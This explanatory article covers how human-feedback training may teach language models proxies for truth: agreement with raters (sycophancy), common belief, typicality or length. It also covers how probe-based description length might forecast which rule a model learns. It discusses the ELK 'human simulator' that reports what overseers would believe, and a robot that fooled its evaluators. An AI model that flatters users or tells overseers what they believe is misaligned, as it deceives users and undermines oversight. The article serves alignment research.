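# Forecasting whether feedback data will teach a model truthfulness or a proxy for it

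## What does it mean for feedback to teach a proxy?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This stage, pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, but the text contains errors, fiction and jokes as well as facts, and a good predictor has to reproduce all of them. Developers therefore train the model further on a much smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning. To make models truthful, they have relied heavily on human judgments of the models' answers.

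A set of human judgments usually fits more than one rule. The answers that raters marked as good may all be true, but they may also all match what the raters already believed, or all sound like an encyclopedia. A model that learns one of these other rules will look truthful wherever the raters checked and may go wrong elsewhere. Researchers want to know before fine-tuning which rule a given model will learn from a given dataset.

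### How judgments become training

The standard recipe dates from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train the pretrained model on example questions with good answers, so that it learns to respond to questions. Raters then compare alternative answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model, altered to take a question and an answer and return a single number. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely.

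The mathematics of the reward model is short. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to question x. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as their example, the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring one is σ(1), or about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the raters' choices. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons, so any scoring rule that fits the choices equally well is an equally good solution.

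Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it uses the same data and so has the same problem. Lambert describes human feedback as one of several components of fine-tuning today. Another is training in which a program checks the answer. Programs can do this in much of mathematics and coding, but no such program exists for most questions about history, medicine or politics.

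The trained model is then used on questions that no rater saw, including some that no rater could have judged. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human evaluators could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, or whether the assistant answers honestly when asked about it.

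### Six answers and three rules

A small invented dataset illustrates the problem. For simplicity, the rater marks single answers as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. The entries about what people believe are made up.

| Answer under judgment | True | What most people believe | Agrees with this rater | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | yes | yes | yes | good |
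| Spiders have six legs. | no | no | no | bad |
| Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. | yes | yes | yes | good |
| Seven times eight is 54. | no | no | no | bad |
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | no | yes | no | bad |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice. | no | yes | yes | good |

A model could follow any of the three middle columns on the first four rows and match the labels. A model that followed common belief would lose marks on the Great Wall row, because this rater knows that the story is a myth. The rater is wrong on the lightning row, so a truthful model would lose marks on it. Only a model that agreed with the rater would match all six labels.

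In this example, truth is the intended concept, the property the developers want the data to teach. Common belief and agreement with the rater are proxies because they fit the labels about as well as truth does but differ from it on other inputs. A separating example is an input whose label would differ between the intended concept and a proxy. The Great Wall row separates truth from common belief, and the lightning row separates truth from both proxies.

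A more careful rater would not solve the problem, because a sincere label always agrees with the person who gives it. Suppose the rater looks up lightning in a reference work and changes her label to "bad". Her belief has changed too, so the row again fits truth and agreement with her equally well. Careful checking can count against a narrower rule, such as agreement with her first impression, but the developers need a label from some other source to separate truth from her considered opinion.

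Separating examples are also easy to miss in a large dataset. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 rows resemble the first four, and that truth and the rater's opinion differ on 50 of the remaining 100. A perfectly truthful model would match 99.5 per cent of the labels, while a perfect imitator of the rater would match 100 per cent. A developer who looked at the overall score could mistake the difference for noise.

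The same thing has happened outside language. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and the evaluators rewarded it because they thought it had grasped the ball. Lang and Forré express this mistake in a formula. Let R(ω) be how much a person values some feature ω of the behaviour, λ(ω) how far the feature is really present, and ε(ω) how far the person believes it to be present. The behaviour is worth the sum of λ(ω)R(ω) over all features, but the feedback equals the sum of ε(ω)R(ω). Both sums use the same values, so they can differ only when the person's beliefs are wrong. Lang and Forré prove that even an observer who knew exactly how the evaluator forms beliefs could in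 general recover the true value of behaviour only up to an ambiguity. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the cases on view cover the combinations of features that can occur. This condition calls for varied data, much like the need for enough separating examples, though real developers do not know their raters' beliefs exactly.

### The human simulator

The best-known statement of the worry is from the Alignment Research Center. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates the machinery that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. A good predictor must then represent the trick internally to forecast the image correctly,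 but a human who sees the image will think the diamond is safe.

To find out what the predictor represents, its builders attach a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on easy cases, where people can be confident about what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do well in this training. The direct translator maps the predictor's internal variables onto human concepts and answers accordingly. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing the actions and the predicted video, and gives that answer.

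If the human labels contain even one mistake, training favours the simulator, which copies the mistake. If the labels are all correct, both reporters have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the data don't favour either one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an explanation for lay readers, compares the choice to a coin flip.

Adding examples on which a truthful reporter and a proxy give different answers can rule out that proxy, but may leave others. For instance, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the cases herself, since she knows what she did. This would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker. Christiano and colleagues argue that training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a much more thorough onlooker, one who thinks of every trick a human operator could devise.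 That reporter would answer all the new examples correctly but still fail on a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

The simulator may become the easier solution as the predictor grows more complex. It has to contain an entire model of how people reason about the world, but the size of that model is fixed. The translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours, but that dictionary grows with the predictor. In the report's example, a predictor represents a room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, while the question remains how many people are in the room. Each added layer can make the translation longer, and at some point it may be more complex than imitating a person. Training methods often encourage simple solutions, and from then on this preference would favor the simulator over the truthful translator.

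Penalizing computing time gives the translator a better chance. The translator can reuse the predictor's work in figuring out what is going on, while the simulator must reason through the human model from scratch. Christiano and colleagues call this approach more hopeful than their others, but note that the human reasoning needed in training may take so little computation that the translator loses its advantage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a remedy that rewards reporters whose answers vary more. This has the same problem, because the simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of random variation, and it still needs less computation than the translator wherever it needed much less before.

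*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* rejects a training strategy if there is one plausible case in which it fails, however unusual. It therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. Whether an actual model would learn to simulate a human more easily than to answer truthfully has to be measured.

### Candidate proxies

Human simulation is a broad category. In practice researchers look for narrower rules, and the rater's approval comes first among them. The usual form is sycophancy, a tendency to endorse what the user says even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues describe how a reward model can absorb the rule that "agreement is good" if raters favour answers that share their premises, and they derive when further training makes the tendency worse. Let p be the share of the model's answers to some question that endorse the user's false belief. Under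 weak training pressure β, their result amounts to

change in p ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (average reward for endorsing − average reward for correcting).

If the model almost never endorses the false belief before training, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so training has little to amplify. Otherwise, training shifts the model toward whichever kind of answer the reward model scores higher.

Preference data can favour agreement even if raters do not like flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets. Ties in agreeableness were the most common outcome in all three, but the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The margins were often largest when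 the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues infer that a dataset full of correct claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general, but they did not test this by training a model on these datasets. The datasets also differed when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, with a margin of 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Counting agreement in the data may not be enough to predict sycophancy, since *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports sycophancy learned from data whose chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones.

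Common belief is a different proxy, as the Great Wall row illustrates. A model can match it without information about the particular rater, and a model trained to predict human writing has probably learned what people generally say. Common belief is also hard to tell from truth with ordinary test questions, because the public is right on most of them.

Raters may also respond to how an answer sounds. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) find that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which draws on their work, the preference for text that is likely under a pretrained model remains even when the answers are matched on correctness. A confident tone could plausibly be a similar proxy, since a hurried rater may well mistake confidence for knowledge.

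Length is the crudest candidate for a proxy. Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected difficulties of training on human feedback. A careful true answer is often longer than a careless false one because it includes qualifications, so a reward model can partly distinguish true answers from false ones by counting words.

These rules can also combine. A reward model produces a graded score and may give some weight to truth, some to agreement and some to length. The useful question is then how much weight each one gets.

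### What researchers can measure beforehand

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations to find out whether they carry a particular piece of information. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* describes probes as a way to translate patterns in activations into information that people can read. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum passes a threshold. If a linear probe can sort true sentences from false ones, the activations contain information that correlates with truth in those sentences. However, the model may never use that information, and the probe may be detecting common belief unless the test includes separating examples.

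A probe's accuracy alone does not show how easy a feature is to extract. Suppose a probe for truth and a probe for common belief both reach 95 per cent accuracy, but the truth probe needs 2,000 labelled sentences and the common-belief probe needs only 20. Common belief is then the more extractable feature. A feature is more extractable when a classifier needs less data or a shorter description to identify it, and researchers can express this in bits, as a description length.

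Salience is a looser term for how prominent a concept is in a model's representations, and it has no agreed measure. Burns and colleagues use it to describe a limitation of their experiments, in which a small model supervises a large one. The large model could learn to imitate its supervisor's errors, or it could apply what it already represents about the task. They expect future models to have salient representations of human behaviour, whereas today's large models may not already represent a small model's mistakes. Imitation may therefore be easier to avoid in these experiments than with human supervisors.

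### What a forecast would contain

A forecaster would start with a pretrained model and a feedback dataset, and predict how the model will behave after fine-tuning on that data, before anyone trains it. For the table above, the forecaster might predict that the fine-tuned model will accept the sentence about lightning and agree with the rater on about four in five separating examples of that kind. The forecaster has to name the candidate rules in advance. Scoring the forecast also requires knowing the true answers to the separating examples.

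The alternative is to train first and test afterwards. Training a small model takes little compute, so a forecast would save little, but larger models need much more. Lambert reports that a single experimental run in research on scaling reinforcement learning can take between 10,000 and 100,000 hours of processor time, and that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 model took 147,000. To fit a probe, researchers need only run the pretrained model over a set of labelled sentences and train a very small classifier. Lambert also puts the cost of the data on the order of $100,000 to $1 million, and a forecast from a pilot sample could come before most of that is spent.

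A forecast could also change what developers look for. Tests after training catch only the failures that someone thought to write a question about. If measurements showed that common belief was far more extractable than truth in a particular model, developers would know to write questions about popular misconceptions, and could add some of them to the training data before training began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a similar step for a different reason. They suggest that developers audit and reweight preference data before training so that the pressure to agree does not concentrate on the cases that call for correction.

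## Do models learn the feature that is easier to extract?

A forecast needs a measurement that researchers can make on a pretrained model and then check against what fine-tuning taught it. Extractability suits this better than salience because it can be measured in bits. Researchers have tested it in experiments on grammar, punctuation and film reviews, where they could decide in advance which feature was the target (the intended concept) and which was the proxy. They could also write as many examples that separate the two as they needed, which is much harder when the target is truth.

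### Counting the bits

Suppose two people have the same 1,000 sentences and copies of the same pretrained model. One, the sender, also has a yes/no label for each sentence, such as whether it mentions an animal. Half the labels are "yes". The sender wants to send the receiver the labels in as few bits as possible. If the receiver can't predict the labels, each one takes one bit, so the message takes 1,000 bits. If the model's representations contain information about animals, the message can be shorter.

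The sender transmits the first 10 labels at one bit each. Both people then train a classifier on these labels, following a procedure they agreed on beforehand so that their classifiers are identical. They use the classifier's predictions to build a code for the next 90 labels, in which likely labels get shorter codes. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. That is one bit at 50 per cent, about 0.1 bits at 93 per cent, and 6.6 bits at 1 per cent, when the classifier was confidently wrong. Both people then retrain the classifier on all 100 labels and use it to code the remaining 900. The total number of bits sent is the description length, and the procedure is called online or prequential coding.

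Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, give the general formula, which they take from a 2020 paper by Voita and Titov. With S blocks of labels ending at positions t₁, t₂ and so on, and K possible labels,

description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1), for i from 1 to S − 1,

where p_i is the probability from a classifier trained on the first i blocks. Here is an invented example with two features.

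| Labels sent | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 bits | 10 × 1 = 10 bits |
| Next 90 | 90 × 0.4 = 36 bits | 90 × 0.9 = 81 bits |
| Last 900 | 900 × 0.1 = 90 bits | 900 × 0.5 = 450 bits |
| Total | 136 bits | 541 bits |

After 10 labels, the classifier for feature A typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 76 per cent, while the one for feature B is still close to guessing. After 100 labels, the probabilities are about 93 and 71 per cent. Even if the two classifiers became equally accurate with more labels, the totals would still reflect how much data each one needed.

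If B is the target and A the proxy, the ratio of proxy to target is 136/541, or about 0.25. A ratio below one means the proxy is easier to extract, so a model fine-tuned on data consistent with both features should rely on the proxy.

How easily a feature can be extracted depends on the model. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues measured this by description length in versions of RoBERTa pretrained on between one million and about 30 billion words. For most grammatical and semantic features, nearly all the fall in description length came within the first 100 million words. Description lengths for a test of commonsense reasoning were too erratic to interpret, but ordinary classifier scores on that test rose significantly only between one billion and 30 billion words. Knowing whether lightning can strike twice is presumably more like common sense than grammar, so a measurement of how easily truth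 can be extracted from a small or lightly trained model may not hold for a larger one.

### Twenty pairs of features

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea that this ratio predicts what a model learns. The work began with a puzzling result from BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google. When researchers fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, it judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Word overlap was usually a good guide in the training data, but 10 per cent of the examples with full overlap had the opposite label. BERT's representations also contained the information needed to do better, since classifiers could use them to identify who did what to whom with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

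Lovering and colleagues proposed that two factors decide which feature a model adopts. The first, which later work calls the extractability hypothesis, is that a model is more likely to use a feature that is easier to extract after pretraining. The second, called the evidence hypothesis, is that a model is less likely to use a proxy when more of the training examples count against it. They measure evidence as the share of training examples in which the proxy is present and the target is absent. The lightning row in the first section's table is such an example, with agreement with the rater as the proxy, but the rater gave it the wrong label. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, the label always follows the target.

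The first test used a small recurrent network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2. The target was one of four features, ranging from easy (the sequence contains a 1) to hard (the first number equals the last). The training set had 200,000 sequences, and the share that contradicted the proxy ranged from zero to 50 per cent. With the easy target, whose ratio was about 1.26, the network made no errors once 0.1 per cent of the sequences contradicted the proxy. With the hard target, whose ratio was about 0.001, the network kept failing even when a large share of the sequences did.

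Very large description lengths partly reflect how badly a particular training procedure does with little data. The hard target's description length was about 398,000 bits, almost twice the number needed to send the 200,000 labels with no classifier. This happened because the early classifiers overfitted their small blocks of data and made confident mistakes, which add many bits.

The main experiments used the language models BERT, RoBERTa, T5, and GPT-2, along with a recurrent network that started from pretrained word vectors called GloVe. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Lovering and colleagues wrote templates for three kinds of grammatical rule: agreement between subject and verb, the use of words like "any" and "ever" that normally need a negation nearby, and gaps such as the missing object in "I know what you recognized". They paired these rules with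 proxies such as sentence length, tense, the presence of a particular word, or whether a certain noun was singular, which gave 20 pairs of target and proxy.

In one pair, the target is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the proxy is whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features and is grammatical. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the proxy and is ungrammatical. If the training data contain only sentences with both features or neither, a model can get every label right using only the proxy.

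For each pair of features, Lovering and colleagues began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. They then introduced proxy-only sentences at seven rates from zero to 50 per cent and trained each model three times at each rate. They recorded the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned model's F-score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) on the test sentences was above 0.99. If the extractability hypothesis is right, this rate should be lower for pairs with a higher ratio, so the correlation should be negative.

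The first column of figures below gives that correlation. The second replaces description length with a similar measure, the area under the validation loss curve. The third comes from a later summary by Lovering and colleagues, who used the average test score as the outcome, so its predicted sign is positive. All are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and range from −1 to 1.

| Model | Ratio against evidence needed | Same, with the alternative measure | Ratio against average test score |
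|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 | 0.73 |
| GloVe network | −0.58 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

All four pretrained language models show the predicted relationship in every column. Their order changes from column to column, so these results don't show that BERT is more predictable than GPT-2. The result for the GloVe network is fragile, probably because it could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even when no proxy was present. For the other models, the relationship is strong but far from exact. A rank correlation of −0.82 accounts for about two thirds of the variation in ranks, and one of −0.50 accounts for a quarter, as calculated by squaring the correlation.

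The most encouraging result for forecasting is that models often learned the target when it was easier to extract than the proxy, even though both features fitted every training example. Because the labels did not distinguish between the two features, the pretrained model or the training method must have determined which one the models learned.

An easy proxy may keep a model from learning a more reliable feature that is harder to extract. Language models usually train on cross-entropy loss, the same −log p as in the coding scheme, where p is the probability the model gives the right label. Each example pushes the model's output in proportion to 1 − p. Once the proxy has raised p to 0.93 on most examples, they exert only 7 per cent of the greatest possible push, which leaves little to drive the learning of anything harder. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a theory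 by Pezeshki and colleagues in which models learn some predictive features during training and leave others unlearned. It also describes an earlier experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, in which image models given two equally predictive features usually favoured the one that a linear classifier could more easily decode from the untrained model.

It matters when extractability is measured, because a feature can be easy to extract after training even if the model does not rely on it as a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) cites a finding by Mendelson and Belinkov that a proxy may be easier to extract from models trained on balanced data, where the proxy alone no longer predicts the label. The 2022 paper attributes this to the fact that some proxies also help determine the right answer in combination with other features. For example, a word like "not" is a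 poor guide to a sentence's label by itself, but a model must notice it to understand the sentence. In the paper's synthetic tests, such features stayed easy to extract no matter how weakly they correlated with the label.

Lovering and colleagues say they did not establish causation. Something else about a pair, such as how often similar sentences occur in the pretraining text, could affect both the ratio and the outcome. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes one feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model needs less evidence to adopt that feature.

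Their measurement was also less independent of fine-tuning than a linear probe would be. They let all of the model's parameters change instead of freezing the pretrained model and training a small classifier on top, so each description length summarizes a series of short fine-tuning runs on a single feature. This makes a close relationship with later fine-tuning less surprising, and it means the measurement takes more compute. It is a separate question whether a probe on frozen activations, which needs less compute, would predict the outcome as well.

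### The same test with rewards

These experiments resemble reward model training, but not the reinforcement learning that follows. Cruz, Pona and colleagues repeated the test for that stage with GPT-2 in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023).

They gave the model the opening of a film review and trained it to continue the text. If the opening contained the target feature, the model should write something positive, and otherwise something negative. A separate language model, already trained to recognize sentiment, scored the result. Write M for that score, x for the prompt and y for the continuation. The reward was

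R(x, y) = M(x + y) if the target is present, and −M(x + y) if it is absent,

rescaled to lie between zero and one. The researchers then adjusted GPT-2 with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

In one task the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the proxy was the word "review" after the rating. That allows four kinds of prompt:

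| Prompt begins | Target present | Proxy present | Rewarded continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/10 review: | yes | yes | positive |
| 3/10: | no | no | negative |
| 3/10 review: | no | yes | negative |
| 8/10: | yes | no | positive |

Prompts of the last kind appeared only in testing. The researchers varied the share of training prompts with the proxy alone and split the rest equally between prompts with both features and prompts with neither.

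With no proxy-only prompts in training, the average reward on the two kinds of separating prompt rose with the ratio of the proxy's description length to the target's, as the extractability hypothesis predicts. The effect of adding proxy-only prompts also fitted the hypothesis. On the tasks with the most extractable targets, the model earned a high reward on these prompts whatever their share in training. On the other three tasks, it needed a larger share of them to do so as the target became harder to extract.

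| Target | Proxy | Ratio | Share of proxy-only prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| A rating above 6 out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| An even number of spaces near the start | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |

The first two ratios are close, and each has a standard deviation of 0.05 over repeated measurements, so their order could be due to chance. Most of the evidence comes from the contrast with the third task. But the share of 0.5 for that task doesn't mean that GPT-2 learned to count spaces. At that share, half of the training prompts contain only the proxy and a quarter contain neither feature, so a model that always writes negative text is right on 75 per cent of them. Cruz and colleagues saw the reward on prompts with both features fall sharply in this condition, and they suggest that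 the model had learned to always write negative text, giving up the proxy without adopting the target.

Cruz and colleagues came closest to isolating extractability when they swapped the two features in the spaces-and-dash task, making the dash the target and the number of spaces the proxy. The swap raised the ratio from 0.19 to 5.64. GPT-2 then learned the target with no evidence against the proxy, and also earned a high reward on prompts with the target alone. Because the model and the two features stayed the same, the result supports the view that the model follows whichever feature it can detect more easily.

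Results on prompts with the target alone were otherwise mixed. More evidence against the proxy improved the reward on these prompts in the rating task, but not in most tasks with hard targets. One reason may be that proxy-only examples are also consistent with the rule of writing positive text only when both features are present. This rule earns full reward on every kind of prompt used in training but fails on prompts with the target alone.

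The same gap could matter for truthfulness. Suppose developers add many popular falsehoods to the training data, all correctly marked as bad. A model could learn to accept only claims that are both true and popular. It would reject the myth about lightning, but also true claims that most people disbelieve. A careful test needs both popular falsehoods and unpopular truths. Lovering and colleagues could rarely construct natural sentences that had the target feature without the proxy, and they left such sentences out of their language-model tests, so the correlations in their study don't cover this failure.

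Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, because those runs had not settled on a good strategy. They argue that this matches normal practice, since developers don't use a model that training has made worse. The results therefore apply only if training succeeds, which a forecaster can't know in advance. They also tested one pair of features at a time and say that real tasks, with many targets and proxies, may show more complicated behaviour.

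The findings held in a second set of experiments on toxic text and in a larger version of GPT-2. The researchers lacked the hardware to measure description lengths for the larger version, so they used those of the smaller model. The correlation remained positive, which hints that the ranking of features by simplicity may carry over between sizes of the same model. However, the largest language model in the two studies has fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than the assistants whose truthfulness developers worry about. The features were also marks and words in a prompt, whereas truth is a property of what the model writes.

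### A fixed cost and a cost per label

The experiments show that extractability and evidence both matter but not how to trade one against the other. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula. They treat a learner as if it were looking for the shortest complete description of its training labels. The description has to include the rule itself and then whatever the rule fails to predict. For N training examples,

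total cost = fixed cost of the rule + N × cost per label under that rule.

A simple rule takes few bits to describe, but if it often gets labels wrong, each label takes more bits to encode. The simple rule therefore gives the shorter total description when there are few examples, but a more accurate rule gives the shorter one once there are enough labels to make up for its extra length.

Marty and colleagues use the coding procedure to estimate the fixed overhead by adding up the extra bits needed to send labels before the classifier reached its final performance. In the invented example, suppose that a classifier trained on all 1,000 labels would need 0.05 bits for each new label, for either feature. Sending 1,000 labels at that rate would take 50 bits. The fixed overhead is then 136 − 50 = 86 bits for feature A and 541 − 50 = 491 bits for feature B.

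Now suppose that developers fine-tune the model on data that B fits better than A by 0.1 bits per label. A proxy would fall behind by about that much if it gave the wrong answer on 1.3 per cent of examples and the model could not tell which ones. The two rules cost the same when

N = (491 − 86) / 0.1 = 4,050.

The proxy gives the shorter description until the dataset reaches 4,050 examples, after which the target does. If the gap is 0.01 bits per label, the change comes at 40,500 examples. If no examples in the data separate the target from the proxy, the gap is zero and the proxy's description stays shorter however large the dataset becomes.

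This calculation includes both hypotheses, with the difference in extractability in the numerator and the evidence in the denominator. It also suggests that forecasting requires both the share of separating examples and the size of the dataset. Lovering and colleagues kept the size of their datasets roughly constant, so their results do not test this. They mostly reported extractability as a ratio, while the formula uses a difference, but they found the same relationship with either.

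More data can also make things worse if the intended concept is simple but predicts the labels imperfectly, while a more complicated rule fits them better. A learner may then start with the intended concept and switch to the complicated rule once the dataset is large enough for the better fit to outweigh the added complexity. The complicated rule could be one that reproduces the raters' mistakes.

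Marty and colleagues tested both cases on images of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether the digit was 5 or higher. The digit's colour was a simple proxy, and a column of pixels at the edge carried a pattern that helped predict the label but took more data to learn. In the first test, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the digit's shape when they had more. In the second, the researchers flipped 15 per cent of the labels so that shape could predict at most 85 per cent of them. As the amount of data grew, the networks relied more on shape until they had a medium amount, then shifted to the edge patterns.

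The predicted and observed points of change had a correlation of 0.976 across settings. This is a much closer fit than in the results for language models, but the conditions were much simpler. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and started from random weights. The researchers could measure each feature by itself by shuffling all the others, and each estimate required training many networks to completion. Even then, the networks moved gradually from one feature to the next, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch. Marty and colleagues name this as a limitation, since real tasks have many partly predictive features that a model can mix, as a reward model may do.

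### What pretraining changes

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the fixed amount a model must learn to use some rules, because the model has already learned part of it. They did not test this, because their experiments involved no pretraining. Two other theory papers from 2026 address the effect of pretraining more directly.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, want to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Their measure is

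excess description length = description length − n × final loss on new examples,

where n is the number of training labels. In the example this is the same subtraction as before, and gives 86 bits for A and 491 for B. They interpret the result as the amount of useful information that the model absorbed from the labels. Random labels contain nothing that helps with new examples, so on average the measure is zero for them, however long training lasts.

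In one of their toy models, the learner starts with a list of equally likely rules and identifies the right one from a single example that only that rule fits. If a pretrained model began fine-tuning with only two candidate rules, truth and common belief, and could use both equally easily, one well-chosen myth might be enough to decide between them. The language models in the earlier experiments often needed far more than one example, so either they were not choosing from a short list of rules in this way, or they strongly favored one rule from the start.

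In another toy model, a rule lowers the loss by one bit per label, but only on 1 per cent of inputs. This lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits, so it can be hard to tell from the average loss or overall accuracy which rule the model has learned.

Donoway and colleagues also prove that their measure depends on the training algorithm. A different learning rate can change the result for the same model and data, so description lengths are comparable only if the researcher keeps the training procedure fixed. They warn that a model may use its first examples to learn the answer format, and recommend counting only the bits for the answer itself. Otherwise, a feature could look hard to extract just because its labels are in an unfamiliar format. The paper consists of proofs and toy models, with the experiments in a companion paper, and it does not compare a target with a proxy.

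How far fine-tuning depends on pretraining at all is the subject of Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They study diagonal linear networks, a very simple kind of network in which each input feature has its own path to the output. Many solutions fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, and the theory determines which one training will select. In one limiting case, training picks the solution with the smallest value of

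Σ (weight in fine-tuning)² / |weight in pretraining|.

A feature that pretraining left with a weight of 4 is then four times easier to use than one with a weight of 1. This is close to the extractability hypothesis, but with strength after pretraining replacing description length. In two other limits, the formula does not include the pretraining weights, so knowing how strong a feature was after pretraining would not help predict the outcome. In a fourth, intermediate case, the network reuses its old features and can also refine a few of them.

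Which case applies depends on how large the weights are at the start of training and how much their size differs between layers. In these networks, the difference between layers doesn't affect which solution pretraining finds, but it does affect the hidden representation, which in turn affects the result of fine-tuning. Two networks can therefore give the same outputs after pretraining and still learn different things from the same new data. This gives forecasters a reason to measure the actual model, with the training settings its developers intend to use.

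Anguita and colleagues checked the theory on larger networks. They pretrained an image classifier on 98 categories of pictures, fine-tuned it on the remaining two, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Changing the scale of the weights affected how well the classifier did on new pictures, broadly as predicted, though the order of individual settings was not always consistent. They also ran small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on modular arithmetic. These tests show that the starting weights influence how well fine-tuning works, but not that a network would learn a proxy instead of the target when the theory predicts it.

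### What a forecaster could do with this

The experiments support a limited forecast. A forecaster who can name the target and the proxy can measure the description length of each in the pretrained model and count the training examples that separate them. If the proxy is much easier to extract and almost no examples count against it, the fine-tuned model will probably rely on the proxy. If the target is easier to extract, the model will probably learn it even from data that fit both. Between these extremes, the model tends to need more separating examples when the ratio of the proxy's description length to the target's is lower. The studies give no general rule for converting a ratio of, say, 0.6 into a required share of separating examples, so a forecaster would have to estimate that share from other pairs of features on the same model.

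The forecaster also needs separate labels for each feature, and the two sets of labels have to differ. If the target and the proxy agree on every sentence, both classifiers train on the same labels, so the description lengths are equal and their ratio is one, whatever the model represents. Lovering and colleagues avoided this by measuring the target only on sentences that contained the proxy, so the classifier had to distinguish those with the target from those without it. Doing the same for truth would require a set of claims that raters believe, with reliable labels for which of them are false.

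Such labels could go straight into the training data instead, but measuring description length may take far fewer of them. A thousand labelled claims might be enough for an estimate, while training on a target feature that is hard to extract could require separating examples throughout a much larger dataset. The forecaster should also compare the method with a pilot run, in which she fine-tunes the model on a small sample of the feedback and tests it on the same claims. Measuring description length without freezing the model already takes several short training runs, so the pilot may need no more compute.

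For truth and common belief, the forecaster would need true claims that few people believe, false claims that many people believe, and a model whose representations let a classifier tell the two properties apart.

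## Is truth represented apart from what people believe?

In the experiments on grammar and film reviews, researchers could measure the target and the proxy separately because the pretrained models carried different information about each. A forecast about truthfulness requires the same to be true of truth and common belief. It depends on three claims: that a classifier can decode truth from a pretrained model's activations, that truth is easier to decode than common belief, and that fine-tuning makes a model use whichever is easier to decode. Most probing research addresses only the first claim.

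### Finding truth without labels

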